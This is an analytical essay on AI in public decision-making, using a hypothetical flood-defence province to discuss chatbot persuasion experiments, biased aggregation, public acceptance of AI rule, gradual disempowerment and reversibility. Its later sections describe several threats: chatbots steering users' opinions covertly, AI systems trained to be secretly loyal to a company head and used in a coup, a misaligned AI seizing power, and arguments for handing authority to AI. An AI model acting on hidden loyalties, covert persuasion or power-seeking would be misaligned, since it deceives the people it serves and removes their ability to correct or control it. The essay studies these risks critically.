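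A campaign that uses chatbots has to attract people to talk to them, whereas experimenters pay their participants. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. They estimated that chatbots could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional advertising, but that campaigns would struggle to reach enough people.

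The experiment by Velez and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks as they would any other. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

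Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 21 percentage points after the open conversation but only about 1 point in the stealth group, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One reason for the gap is that 40 percent of the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But even if the entire effect fell on the other 60 percent, they moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, so passing remarks must also be much weaker than a real argument.

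This is good evidence that a company would find it hard to shift opinion secretly through chats about recipes and holidays, but it is less reassuring about AI advisers. A councillor who asks for a briefing on the flood schemes has already raised the topic, whereas a stealthy chatbot has to wait for an opening. In a side test, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those people's views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

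### Choosing whose values count

Someone can also manipulate a collective decision without changing any adviser's answer. Suppose the province asks an AI system to work out what its people want and choose the flood scheme accordingly. Baum identifies three choices the system's designers must make: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

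Suppose 50 people in the capital want the walls, while 40 villagers and 20 seasonal farm workers want the basins. If only permanent residents count, the walls win by 50 to 40. If the workers count too, the basins win by 60 to 50. If the workers don't count but the villagers' votes count double because they care twice as much, the basins win by 80 to 50. People could defend any of these rules in good faith, so designers who wanted the basins could calculate the results first and then announce a principle that makes the basins win. Designers could also bias the measurement of people's preferences by asking a loaded question, such as whether the province should "protect its capital from catastrophe".

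Even under fair rules, people can interfere by keeping opponents from taking part or by spreading propaganda. Voters can also misstate their own preferences, and the theorists Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under common conditions no voting rule removes the incentive to do so. Baum adds that if AI systems themselves had standing, someone could outvote everyone else by copying software, and a single attack could change the values of all the copies. Personal delegates, which only represent people, would carry a similar risk because one attack on a widely used model could alter millions of votes.

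A society can't settle these rules just by asking its members what they want, because it would already need rules for counting their answers. The province could at least choose the rules before anyone knows which scheme they would benefit, and publish what the result would have been under the main alternative rules.

### A small slant that everyone shares

Large independent errors do surprisingly little damage to a big group's decision. Suppose *n* residents each ask an assistant about the basins, and each assistant distorts its user's rating by a shared slant *b* plus a random error of typical size σ. The average distortion is then roughly

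*b* ± σ/√*n*.

If a million residents make random errors of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average shifts by only about 0.02 points. If their AI assistants share a slant of half a point, the average shifts by half a point however many people take part, which in this case is 25 times as much. No user would notice half a point, and comparing advice with a neighbour wouldn't reveal it, because the neighbour's assistant has the same slant.

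Errors in AI advice can distort a collective decision even when they are only weakly correlated. If the correlation between any two assistants' errors is 0.01, the errors of a million assistants average out no better than those of 100 independent ones. This undermines the Condorcet jury theorem's case for large electorates. It also means that a supplier can truthfully describe its assistant as nearly neutral for each user even though the assistant changes the result of a close referendum.

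Pournaras and colleagues report that voting methods designed to represent more voters, such as those used in the Swiss city of Aarau, reduce the effect of biases in AI voting assistance. *Generative AI voting*, which simulates AI representatives in US elections and a city's vote on local projects, also finds that fairer voting methods are more resilient. When a city funds many projects, a slight slant in the AI's advice may change only one or two of them, but the province can fund only one flood scheme, so the same slant could change which one is chosen.

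### Remedies and their limits

When rival systems have opposite slants, how far they cancel out depends on how many people use each one. If an assistant with 70 percent of the market pushes ratings one point towards the walls, and another with 30 percent pushes them one point towards the basins, the average still moves 0.4 points towards the walls. Competition also doesn't correct slants that rivals share, such as the extra inaccuracy in arguments for right-leaning candidates. Rivals are more useful as a check, because the council could put the same question to two unrelated systems and have its staff investigate wherever the answers differ.

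A public model would move the power to steer from companies to a government that wants to be re-elected. Open models, which anyone can download, let outsiders test a fixed version for as long as they like. But outsiders can still miss a slant even when they have the files, and campaigners can retrain an open model to persuade, as the researchers did with the small one.

Auditors can look for political bias by using the same wording to ask a system for the best case for the walls and the best case for the basins, then comparing the answers' accuracy, length and concessions. This should catch imbalances like the one in the arguments about a basic income. Stealthy steering is harder to catch, because the subject came up in only two or three of each user's dozens of conversations. Auditors would need either a large number of ordinary conversations or access to the system's instructions. They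 also need a standard of neutrality, and equal treatment is the wrong standard when the evidence clearly favours one side.

Disclosing that an adviser is an AI seems to do little to reduce its persuasiveness. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a person or as an AI, both immediately and five weeks later. Knowing what the AI's owner wants would be more useful. Vargiu and Nai call for openness about what companies train their models to do and for limits on political outreach. Publishing a system's instructions would turn some hidden steering into open advocacy, but it wouldn't reveal a slant the owner doesn't know about.

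The debating experiment suggests a simpler precaution. The province could limit official AI briefings to a page or two and release them several weeks before the vote, so people have time to check claims and hear replies. This would reduce AI's advantage but not remove its influence, because a short briefing can still be selective, and the AI in the experiment was as persuasive as elite debaters when its messages were about as long as a human's.

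The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, as it does on lawyers, requiring an assistant's supplier to put the user's interests ahead of its own. This would directly prohibit a supplier from steering users for its own benefit. The duty would be harder to apply to flattery, which can look like loyalty and is enjoyed by many users, so it would have to cover what helps people judge well and not only what pleases them. Loyalty to each user also wouldn't protect the group, because a loyal delegate might mislead other people's delegates to get its user a better deal, unless it also had a duty to be honest with them.

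## Whether people accept decisions made with AI

Suppose the river province's AI advisers are accurate and loyal, and the council takes their advice and votes for the walls. The villagers have still lost, and they may pay the flood levy anyway or withhold it and block the bulldozers.

People accept a decision when they go along with it, whatever they think of it. A decision is legitimate when whoever made it had the right to bind them. People sometimes accept decisions that aren't legitimate. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, many people repaid debts that the government had no legal right to claim. They can also resist a legitimate decision. If an elected council hears the farmers, follows its own rules and orders the basins, then on most theories of legitimacy its decision binds the farmers, even if they padlock their gates.

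Surveys rarely measure either of these. They record what people believe about an arrangement or say they would prefer, which is closer to legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense.

### Replacing politicians, according to polls

The best-known poll on AI rule is from January 2021, before chatbots were widely available. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked what they thought of "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and filling the empty seats with an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests".

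In Europe, 51 percent were in favour, though only 16 percent strongly. Support was 66 percent in Spain, 59 in Italy and 56 in Estonia, but 46 in Germany, 44 in the Netherlands and 31 in the United Kingdom. Outside Europe, support was 75 percent in China and 40 in the United States. The European figure matches a simple average of the nine countries, which counts Estonia as much as Germany, and weighting by population would lower it to about 50 percent. The survey had only about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points.

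The wording probably raised support. Someone who only wanted a smaller parliament could say yes, and the question presupposed that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests. It also had no "don't know" option. When the same survey included that option in a question about whether Europe should side with the US or China, 41 percent of Europeans chose it. IE University announced that half of Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots", although it had asked about replacing only some of them.

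The same people were much less keen on AI making decisions about their own affairs. Only 30 percent of Europeans would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments, and 33 percent on a work visa. Since approving a payment is simpler than making laws, this suggests that many of them were expressing an opinion of politicians rather than judging AI's competence.

In an earlier IE University poll of 2,500 European adults, conducted in January 2019, a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, as the World Economic Forum (2019) reported. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre, similarly said this "probably relates" to growing mistrust of governments and politicians, according to TechCentral. Neither poll tested that explanation. The two polls also asked different questions, so support didn't necessarily double between 2019 and 2021.

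### Surveys since chatbots

Americans were more sceptical about AI's role in government. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Sixty percent said AI should play no role in "making decisions about how to govern the country", while 23 percent would accept a small role and 4 percent a big one. Most of the rest were unsure.

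Yet 70 percent accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, the task that went badly wrong in the Netherlands. The question didn't specify what would happen after the AI found a suspicious claim, so some people may have imagined software that flags the form for a careful official, and others a system that stops payments.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people about AI, asks whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In its fourth survey round, in 2025, nearly 38 percent of 1,052 participants in 68 countries agreed, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In the ninth round, it found that 36.6 percent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed when asked a similar question about elected representatives.

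Someone can agree that AI could make better decisions without wanting it to decide, and can still ask Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, reports that 58 percent thought AI could make better decisions than "local elected representatives", but only 28 percent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The 58 percent figure is about 20 points above the organisation's other results, and the word "local" seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so neither figure is a reliable measure of support for AI rule.

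People answering such questions have to imagine the system, and many probably think of the chatbot they already use. But a government would usually buy its system from a company. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 36.9 percent of participants distrusted AI companies, while only 15.5 percent distrusted AI chatbots. Support might therefore fall once a government named its supplier. A better survey would describe a particular system, including who built it, what it decides and how to appeal its decisions, and ask the same people about a human official doing the same job.

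### Human, AI, or both

Experiments come closer to this because they randomly assign people to read about different decision-makers. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 Germans to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate and rated AI that supported people more favorably than AI that replaced them, as the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) notes. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most opportunity to take part, but they rated the process and results about equally whether politicians worked alone or with AI.

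Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the effect of learning more about a system. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. The descriptions had either human officials or AI doing the work. Those with AI explained its benefits, and some added a paragraph about one risk: that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

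Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added a risk, that sense rose to around 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

The researchers expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early benefits win support for AI and wider use then makes people aware of its risks. Their results are compatible with this, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The descriptions of human officials covered how they do the work now, but left out that they can be slow, hard to understand and hard to challenge. A paragraph about those faults might have reduced trust too. The experiment shows that people react strongly to learning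 about such risks, but it doesn't show that they would mind them less in a human bureaucracy.

### When people lose

People's judgments of whether a system is fair can depend on whether it decided in their favour. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu varied both what an algorithm decided about the participants and what they learned about it. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of telling them that it was very biased against particular groups. So if the province's AI chose the walls, a high fairness rating from the capital would be weak evidence that it had treated the villages fairly.

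The harder test is losers' consent, political scientists' term for whether people whose preferred outcome loses still accept the result as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI could strengthen this consent by letting people hear from those on the other side. In their experiment, AI interviewed people, predicted their views and picked out relevant parts of what they had said, but it made no decisions.

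The 181 participants were online workers in the US and included liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, jobs and views. About a week later, everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, strong priority for domestic applicants in hiring, and the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality.

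After each vote, about half of the interviewed participants and half of those not interviewed saw a chart of the people the AI had interviewed. Each person appeared as a figure, placed further right if the AI expected them to support the proposal more, and higher if their experiences were more relevant. Participants who saw the chart had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They could read interview excerpts and hear them in the person's own voice, and then had to guess how that person would vote. On average, they listened to about six minutes of audio. The remaining participants went straight from voting to the result.

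The researchers then showed everyone a prearranged result that went against their own vote, with the majority's decision and a short justification. For those who saw the chart, they picked profiles whose average view matched the result, so supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse.

The table shows how much the chart changed people's answers, in standard deviations. The figures for interviewed people are sums of the study's estimates.

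| Outcome | Not interviewed | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group reached its decisions | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| Trusted the process and its results | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Felt heard | +0.29 | +0.09 |
| Respected the other participants | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Learned about the others' views | +1.42 | +1.07 |

The chart helped people who hadn't been interviewed more than those who had, although with so few participants some of these differences may be due to chance. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people had invested more in the process and so resented losing more. The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on trust. In consultations like Camden's, asking people for their views at length may likewise make it harder for them to accept that they lost.

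The chart didn't measurably change anyone's position on the proposals or make people more willing to talk to the other participants. It improved people's opinion of the process much more than their willingness to follow its decisions. Agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" rose by about 1.5 points, apparently on a seven-point scale. Their stated willingness to follow decisions they disagreed with rose by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. The decisions were also imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by agreeing to follow them, unlike a villager who has to pay for somebody else's walls.

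In follow-up interviews, several participants wanted better reasons than the size of the majority. One objected that "because the majority of people supported this" does not show whether a policy is good for business. Others wanted a chance to revise the proposals or vote again.

One participant who hadn't seen the chart suspected that the process was "rigged", and in a sense it was, because the researchers had fixed the result. Another, who had seen the chart, doubted the percentages until hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were real. The profiles were real, but the researchers had selected them to fit the result so that they could study how people react to losing. A dishonest government could use the same method to make a false count convincing. To prevent this, the province could publish how it selects the profiles and let outsiders count the actual votes.

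### Corrupt and biased officials

People usually prefer human decision-makers, but Noah Castelo found in *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024) that they resisted algorithms less when they saw the humans as corrupt. Concern about bias can have a similar effect. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported four studies with 2,819 people in the US and Singapore. Drawing attention to unequal medical outcomes made participants more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients should get priority.

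Corruption might also explain some of the national differences in IE University's 2021 poll. Europeans overall said ending corruption was the most important step towards improving their belief in democracy. Sweden was the only country to rank better welfare above it, and 47 percent of Swedes favoured giving seats to an algorithm, well below the figures for Spain and Italy. But corruption can't be the whole explanation, because the British also ranked ending it above better welfare, and they were the least in favour of giving seats to an algorithm.

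Preferring AI to a corrupt official is reasonable if the AI is honest. Diella shows why people need to check whether it is, because Albanian prosecutors are conducting a corruption investigation into senior officials at the agency that built it. People who prefer AI may also want any independent decision-maker, and an outside auditor or a foreign judge might satisfy them just as well. Experiments that compare only a corrupt human with an algorithm can't show whether people want AI in particular or just someone independent.

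### What acceptance is worth

Acceptance matters because governments can't force everyone to comply. If each of the province's two million voters owes a flood levy and 1 percent refuse to pay, the courts have 20,000 cases. If 5 percent refuse, the courts have 100,000, and people who have paid may wonder why they did. An arrangement could break down if the people who lose out reject it, even if it makes good decisions. Instrumentalists can count that disorder as a bad outcome, so on their view acceptance contributes to legitimacy. Proceduralists may still consider the procedure unjust even if the province is peaceful.

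The experiments also support explaining decisions to the people who lose. But an explanation can win acceptance either by showing people that a decision was reasonable or by making them less inclined to question an unreasonable one, and trust ratings rise in both cases. Villagers who object because the culvert blocks every November are giving the council information it needs, and a display that calmed them down would make the decision worse.

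The province could test its explanations by sending them to a random half of the households that lost, then comparing how many in each half pay the levy on time and how many appeal. Independent reviewers could judge the appeals without knowing which half they came from. If the explanations reduced only groundless appeals, they would be helping people understand the decision. If they also reduced well-founded appeals, the province would be gaining acceptance by discouraging people from correcting its mistakes.

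## Losing control over time, and whether a handover can be reversed

The residents of the river province could accept every decision made with AI and still lose the ability to make different ones. Suppose the council starts by using an AI system only to forecast floods. Three years later, it lets the system open the sluice gates at night, when no engineer is on duty. The system's forecasts turn out better than the engineers', so the council stops replacing engineers who retire. After ten years the system also sets the maintenance budget, because it has data on which gates are wearing out. Five years after that, a councillor asks whether too much of the budget goes to the capital, and nobody on the staff can answer without using the system.

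A handover is a transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems. It can happen through a series of steps that each make sense given the one before, without anyone proposing or deciding on AI rule.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose control like this, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to take power. Their argument is a causal chain:

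1. Governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI that can do the same work removes much of that need.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that hand over the most work and decisions to AI.
4. People's influence therefore shrinks without anybody seizing it, perhaps until they can't win it back.

In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little say in where their society goes. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities.

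The first link rests on history. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to give them reasons to cooperate. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, though it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work, come closest to an exception. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi and Omani citizens live fairly well but have little political power, which is closer to the milder version of the argument.

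Researchers disagree about how oil affects politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Even if they are right, a finding about transitions to democracy is weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would decay. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners do well in many democracies although most no longer work, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote under rules that a working population sustains.

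The second link is residents' leverage, which shrinks as the province depends less on their taxes. Suppose those taxes supply 80 percent of the province's revenue. If 5 percent of residents refuse to pay, the province loses about 4 percent of its income. If three equally large AI companies later supply 80 percent and residents only 20, the same protest would cost the province 1 percent, while a single company could cost it almost 27 percent by leaving.

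*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary, replies that people who lose their wages can still have an income, because they would own the companies and the computers, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Businesses and film-makers would also still have to please customers with money. This is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose economic power, but it doesn't help a villager who owns no shares. The province could share out the AI companies' profits, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave her relying for income on a government that no longer needed her.

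On the third link, a company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a neighbour that has automated its own. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI would be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. The commentary is more hopeful about coordination, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would badly want to keep control and, if alignment works, would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. Competition also doesn't require AI systems to own anything, since an investor can let an AI manage her money and still own it.

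In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant, loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might find cleverer ways to commit to threats in advance, which could make a settlement harder. The co-author isn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, and considers that question the crux.

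The last link assumes that people won't stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include forces that reinforce one another but leave out those that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

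But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so this kind of resistance gets weaker as the second link takes hold. People can still vote, but their votes have less effect if the government can ignore them with few consequences. The commentary suggests that because the process is gradual, we can wait and respond to problems as they appear. But gradual change also makes waiting risky, because people have the most leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

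The chain explains more convincingly how most people could lose influence than how everyone could. The commentary supports a similar view, and includes a rough guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Seizures of power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar, who works at the research organisation Forethought, described two ways this could happen. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to be secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next.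 If governments and armies bought those systems, he could use them to take over. Or a head of state could openly insist that the government's AI obey him instead of the law, and then cancel an election.

Hadshar also worries about slower routes that need no coup. AI systems owned by large technology companies might help parties select their candidates, who would then compete to offer jobless voters the most generous handouts. Elections would continue, but a small group would decide foreign policy and which AI systems to build. According to Qureshi, who interviewed her, she favours remedies such as giving several branches of government access to the best AI and building AI tools that help people understand what is going on.

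An AI system might also take power for aims of its own. Dung (2024), in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, argues for this in four steps. First, it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Second, incentives and coordination failures will lead somebody to build it. Third, some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many actors may build powerful AI. Fourth, a misaligned system of this kind would try to take power from people, because doing so would help with a very wide range of misaligned aims. The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because a system can have a slightly wrong aim without pursuing it ruthlessly, although the argument requires only one capable system that does.

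AI rule makes a takeover by a misaligned AI easiest, because the AI already has the power it would otherwise have to seize. Technocracy and AI-advised legislatures are more exposed to gradual disempowerment, since ministers and councillors can keep their titles while the staff who could challenge the AI's advice disappear. A would-be dictator gains most when a single AI system serves the whole government. AI mediators are the safest of the five arrangements if residents vote on the drafts themselves. Personal delegates divide power among their owners, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing them to help people keep up with AI-run institutions. But if many delegates used the same model and it had a secret loyalty, power would no longer be divided.

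### The case for handing over on purpose

Some people think a handover could be the best thing that ever happened to us. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes the most developed recent case. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, whose newsletter published it as a personal guest post. The argument runs:

1. AI systems could become far more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people.
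2. Advanced technology will raise enormous moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds (AI systems that can feel) and how to use the resources of space. Wrong answers could waste most of the future's value.
3. People are unlikely to get these answers right. Nearly every past society did terrible things, and people often ignore moral arguments even when they accept them.
4. AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics, and change their values when they find good reasons, are more likely to get them right and to act on them.
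5. So people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to such systems.

The handover would come only after strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, reason well about philosophy, have stable preferences and don't want to lock in their current values. They would also need to be vastly more intelligent than people and to have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. The handover could then happen gradually, for example by giving digital minds political rights until they outnumbered human voters.

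Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping people in charge with AI as their adviser, since giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play. The argument adds that people would be most likely to reject advice where their moral views were most mistaken. The chess comparison is incomplete because the province's residents disagree about what a good flood policy should achieve, while everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess.

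The essay responds to the common fear that such systems would reach conclusions people find alien by arguing that human values will change greatly over the centuries anyway, unless somebody locks in today's. That would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on us forever. The essay also argues that if there are moral truths, they are what we would care about if we thought more clearly, so we already have reason to follow them. If there are none, it says the systems should look for a compromise among the values people would hold after reflection. It adds that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space.

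The offer of the solar system is the best of these replies, because it would let people keep governing themselves. The point about change is weaker. My grandchildren may disagree with me, but they will do so by living and arguing with one another, which gives me no reason to let somebody else choose their values now. Handing over the choice would also deprive people of the shared moral achievements that Donahue thinks they need.

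Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when the systems were ready. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests of philosophical skill. But philosophers disagree about most of the important questions, so a test could reward good arguments without showing whether the conclusions were true, and a very persuasive AI might score highly.

Another objection is that somebody could take control of the handover by copying digital minds to outvote everyone else, the danger Baum described. Bentham's Bulldog would regulate who may create powerful AI, and might require the leading companies' systems to agree on a plan before governments acted on it. That would help, though less if the systems made the same mistakes.

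Much of the argument also depends on how many digital minds there could be. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, and concludes that their interests outweigh people's loss of political power. If a small chance of so large a benefit is enough to justify that loss, it could justify taking almost any right from people alive today, which is a reason to distrust this part of the argument. Someone who rejects it can still accept that people should treat digital minds well, and can want AI's advice on how to do so.

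### Rost's six tests

Rost asks whether a system far more capable than any person could hold authority properly, and makes the question as easy as possible for the system's supporters. The system at least tries to do its job, a constitution limits it to one area, people can override it, and its mandate must be renewed regularly. It must pass all six tests:

| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
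| Legitimacy | Does the system have a defensible right to rule, for reasons people can assess? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a forum understand its conduct, demand answers and impose consequences? | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
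| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Does government keep working if the system fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability itself, so it would affect any version of the arrangement. Institutions might repair two other kinds of failure. Several systems could check one another, so that no single breakdown would be fatal, and independent judges could enforce limits on what each system decides. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because a legislature that sees a system do well will want to let it decide more, and an emergency may push it past its mandate. Many problems also cross the boundaries between mandates. For example, a system that manages floods may need to control farming.

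In existing institutions, one safeguard can make up for another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question and replace its head. Rost argues that with a far more capable system, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because all three depend on people being able to evaluate what the system does.

This conclusion depends on the system's reasoning being beyond human understanding even in principle. Rost accepts that the conclusion about legitimacy would change if people only lacked the tools to inspect that reasoning. Even if the reasoning stayed incomprehensible, a government could limit powerful systems to tasks whose results people can check, such as flood forecasts.

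### What reversing a handover takes

A law that lets people end an arrangement doesn't make the arrangement reversible. A handover is reversible at a given time if the people living under it could still do five things before the damage became permanent:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Judge the problem without relying on the system.
3. Agree to act.
4. Enforce the decision, even if the system or its owner resists.
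5. Run their affairs afterwards.

Failing at any one of these leaves people stuck. If each had an 80 percent chance of succeeding and they were independent, all five would succeed only 33 percent of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a province that loses its engineers becomes worse at noticing problems, judging them and taking over.

A gradual loss of control is hard to notice when results are good. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major decisions made mainly by AI and the complexity of new laws. The province could also ask its engineers each year to explain a sample of the system's decisions without the system's help. If the share they could explain fell from 90 percent to 60 percent over five years, the council would have a warning long before a disaster.

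A power of recall lets the council dismiss the system by a vote, but it helps directly only with enforcement, and only if somebody can carry out the dismissal. In ancient Rome, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Rost recounts how Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked while a dictator's peers could judge and punish him. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar, whose armies had beaten his rivals, became dictator for life.

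The province could prepare by giving people in several institutions the ability to disconnect the system, and by holding drills in which staff run the gates for a week without it. Without such drills, the council wouldn't know whether it could switch the system off. Giving AI systems the vote would be especially hard to undo, because once they outnumbered human voters, taking the vote away from them would need their support.

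An expiry date makes the arrangement easier to end because its supporters need a majority to renew it, whereas under a power of recall its opponents need a majority to end it. Suppose 14 of the 30 councillors want to end the arrangement, 10 want to keep it and 6 can't decide, and any motion needs 16 votes. The 14 opponents can't pass a recall, but an expiry date would end the arrangement because its supporters can't find 16 votes to renew it.

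Letting powers expire unless they are renewed can work in practice. Several surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress didn't agree on renewing them. But renewal can become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and US presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. If nobody else can run the flood gates, even councillors who distrust the AI system that runs them will vote to renew it.

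### Keeping people who can take over

Of these safeguards, only keeping a human staff helps people judge a problem for themselves and run things afterwards. It fails if the staff lose their skills, and there is some evidence that they would. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

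Some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, but many had trouble recognising a failed instrument or keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Similarly, an engineer who took over the flood gates might remember how to open them but not know when to.

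New staff may never learn the skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48 percent, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so the effect depends on how people use AI.

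The province would therefore need to keep hiring engineers and give them real decisions to make. If it employed 40, lost 5 percent a year and hired nobody, it would have about 14 older engineers left after twenty years. To give engineers real decisions, it could choose two of its twenty districts by lot and have them run the flood defences there without AI, moving to different districts every few years. If the AI would prevent €50 million of damage a year across the whole province and engineers would prevent €45 million, running a tenth of the districts without AI would add about €500,000 a year in flood damage, and the province could compensate the residents affected.

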